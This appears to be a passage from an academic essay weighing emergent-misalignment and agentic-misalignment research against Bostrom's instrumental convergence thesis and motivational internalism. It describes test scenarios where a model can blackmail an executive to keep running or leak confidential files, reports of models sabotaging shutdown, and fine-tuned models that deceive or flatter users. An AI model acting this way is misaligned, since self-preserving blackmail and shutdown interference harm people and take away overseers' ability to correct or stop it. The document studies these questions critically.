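Researchers usually have another language model grade the answers, and the results depend on which model they use. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on scatological material, 4.52 per cent were. So a 5 per cent rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code may have nothing to do with the code being harmful.

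Domingues and colleagues tried to control for such effects. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out items on the subject each model had been trained on. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The comparison models showed almost no increase in misconduct, which suggests that the content of the answers matters and that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the problem. This finding doesn't conflict with Gupta and colleagues' result, because the harmless data Gupta and colleagues used was deliberately unusual. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

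*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its experiments confirmed that narrow training can cause misalignment. A few good examples seemed to cure it almost immediately, but most of that apparent cure depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again.

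An aim that researchers can switch back and forth like this doesn't look much like the stable final goal of a paperclip maximiser. But the result isn't evidence against goal preservation, because the models had no way to influence whether they were retrained. The experiments therefore don't show what the models would have done if they could have prevented it.

### Tests in which models can act

Most tests of emergent misalignment record what a model says when someone asks it a question. Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment tests, by Lynch and colleagues, put a model in a fictional company with tools to read, send and forward emails and search files. In one scenario, the model can forward a compromising email to blackmail an executive into letting it continue operating. In another, it can leak confidential files to a competitor. The blackmail scenario is close to a direct test of the rewritten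 convergence thesis, because the model can try to keep itself running by harming someone else.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a replication of both scenarios with four newer models: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran each scenario three times per model with each of two ways of prompting it to reason. No model took the harmful action in any of the 48 runs. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, some responses reached the length limit before the model had finished declining, though it had rejected the blackmail in its reasoning up to that point.

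With only six runs per model in each scenario, the replication could easily have missed occasional misconduct. A model that blackmailed people in one run in ten would have a 53 per cent chance of never doing so in six runs. *Narration-of-Thought* also suggests that the scenarios have been public for so long that developers' training now covers them, and that a proper test would need harder and less familiar ones. If that is right, training removed a particular kind of conduct from models that could still send the email. That is encouraging for those scenarios but is little evidence about how the models would behave in others. Bostrom expects a machine that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal to change its behaviour when the situation changes. He would predict that such a machine would behave well in a familiar test, as would a machine that meant well.

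### Whether the conduct shows a final goal

Even if a newer model had sent the blackmail email, it would still be unclear whether it wanted to survive. Gupta and colleagues list several processes that could produce the same behaviour. The model might have been following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, applying a habit such as "finish the task" that was rewarded in training, or pursuing a goal of its own.

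They illustrate the problem with a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated further and found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguity in the instructions and from incentives to complete the task. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such results don't yet distinguish self-preservation from these simpler explanations.

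*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly criticises research on AI "scheming", comparing it with earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers assumed they would recognise language when they saw it. When a model has two conflicting goals and acts on the second, researchers need a theory of how it chooses between them to judge whether it is scheming or following instructions, but they leave that theory unstated. The scenarios used in this research are also often elaborate fictions that seem to encourage bad behaviour.

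One of these simpler explanations, that the models were trying to finish their tasks, conflicts with Bostrom's thesis less than it seems to. He claims that machines will try to survive because survival helps them achieve other goals, such as finishing a task. The critics have shown that the models were probably not pursuing survival for its own sake, but he doesn't claim they would. If a model interferes with its shutdown because it predicts that it can't finish its task otherwise, that is instrumental convergence on a small scale. If it has only learned to remove whatever interrupts its work, without predicting anything, its behaviour is closer to a reflex.

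Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by changing the situation. If ambiguity causes the interference, it should stop when the instructions make clear that shutdown takes priority. If role-play is the cause, interference should become rarer when the prompt reads less like a thriller. A model with a habit of finishing tasks should allow the shutdown once it has no task left. A model pursuing a goal of its own should look for another route when someone blocks the first. These tests are better evidence than a single dramatic transcript, but none is decisive, since a goal might also affect behaviour only in certain situations.

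Emergent misalignment raises the same question. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in the kinds of misconduct they showed. Some kinds, such as deceiving people, might serve a hidden aim. But the researchers also counted making up facts and flattering the user as misconduct. It is hard to think of one final goal that would make a model do more of both, and a loose shift in character explains the increase more easily.

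For some purposes, it doesn't matter why a model behaved as it did. A leak of a company's files does the same harm if the model was only playing a part. The explanation matters for forecasting, because different explanations lead to different predictions about untested situations.

### Whether any of this tests internalism

Suppose a model in the blackmail scenario wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the email. This looks like a counterexample to motivational internalism, which ties sincere moral judgement to motivation. An internalist can reply, as with Dung's unmoved professor, that the model produced the right words without judging anything, like an actor who condemns murder on stage. She could also say that the model judged sincerely but its motivation was too weak, or, on the weaker version of internalism, that the model isn't practically rational.

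The 48 runs without misconduct don't support internalism either. The models rejected blackmail in their reasoning and didn't commit it, as an internalist would expect of sincere judges, but developers train models both to say such things and to behave accordingly, so the two could go together without any necessary connection. Emergent misalignment is even less relevant, because a model that advocates wiping out humanity isn't calling something wrong while doing it. Its fine-tuning seems to have changed what it says about right and wrong along with the advice it gives.

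Testing internalism requires a sign of sincerity that doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. If a man is unmoved by his promises, we can ask whether he understands the word "promise", feels guilty or would criticise others for the same indifference. It is unclear which of these would count as evidence about a language model, since it can produce the right words in every case. If the internalist treats the absence of motivation as proof of insincerity, no behaviour can refute her. Nor can we use her view to predict what a model will do after writing that blackmail is wrong.

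A forecaster can instead measure how often models do what they have just called wrong. Suppose a model performs an act in 10 of the 100 runs where it calls the act wrong, and in 40 of the 100 runs where it doesn't. Its moral remarks then help predict what it will do, whether or not it means them. Internalists, their critics and error theorists can all use these rates, although another round of fine-tuning might change them.
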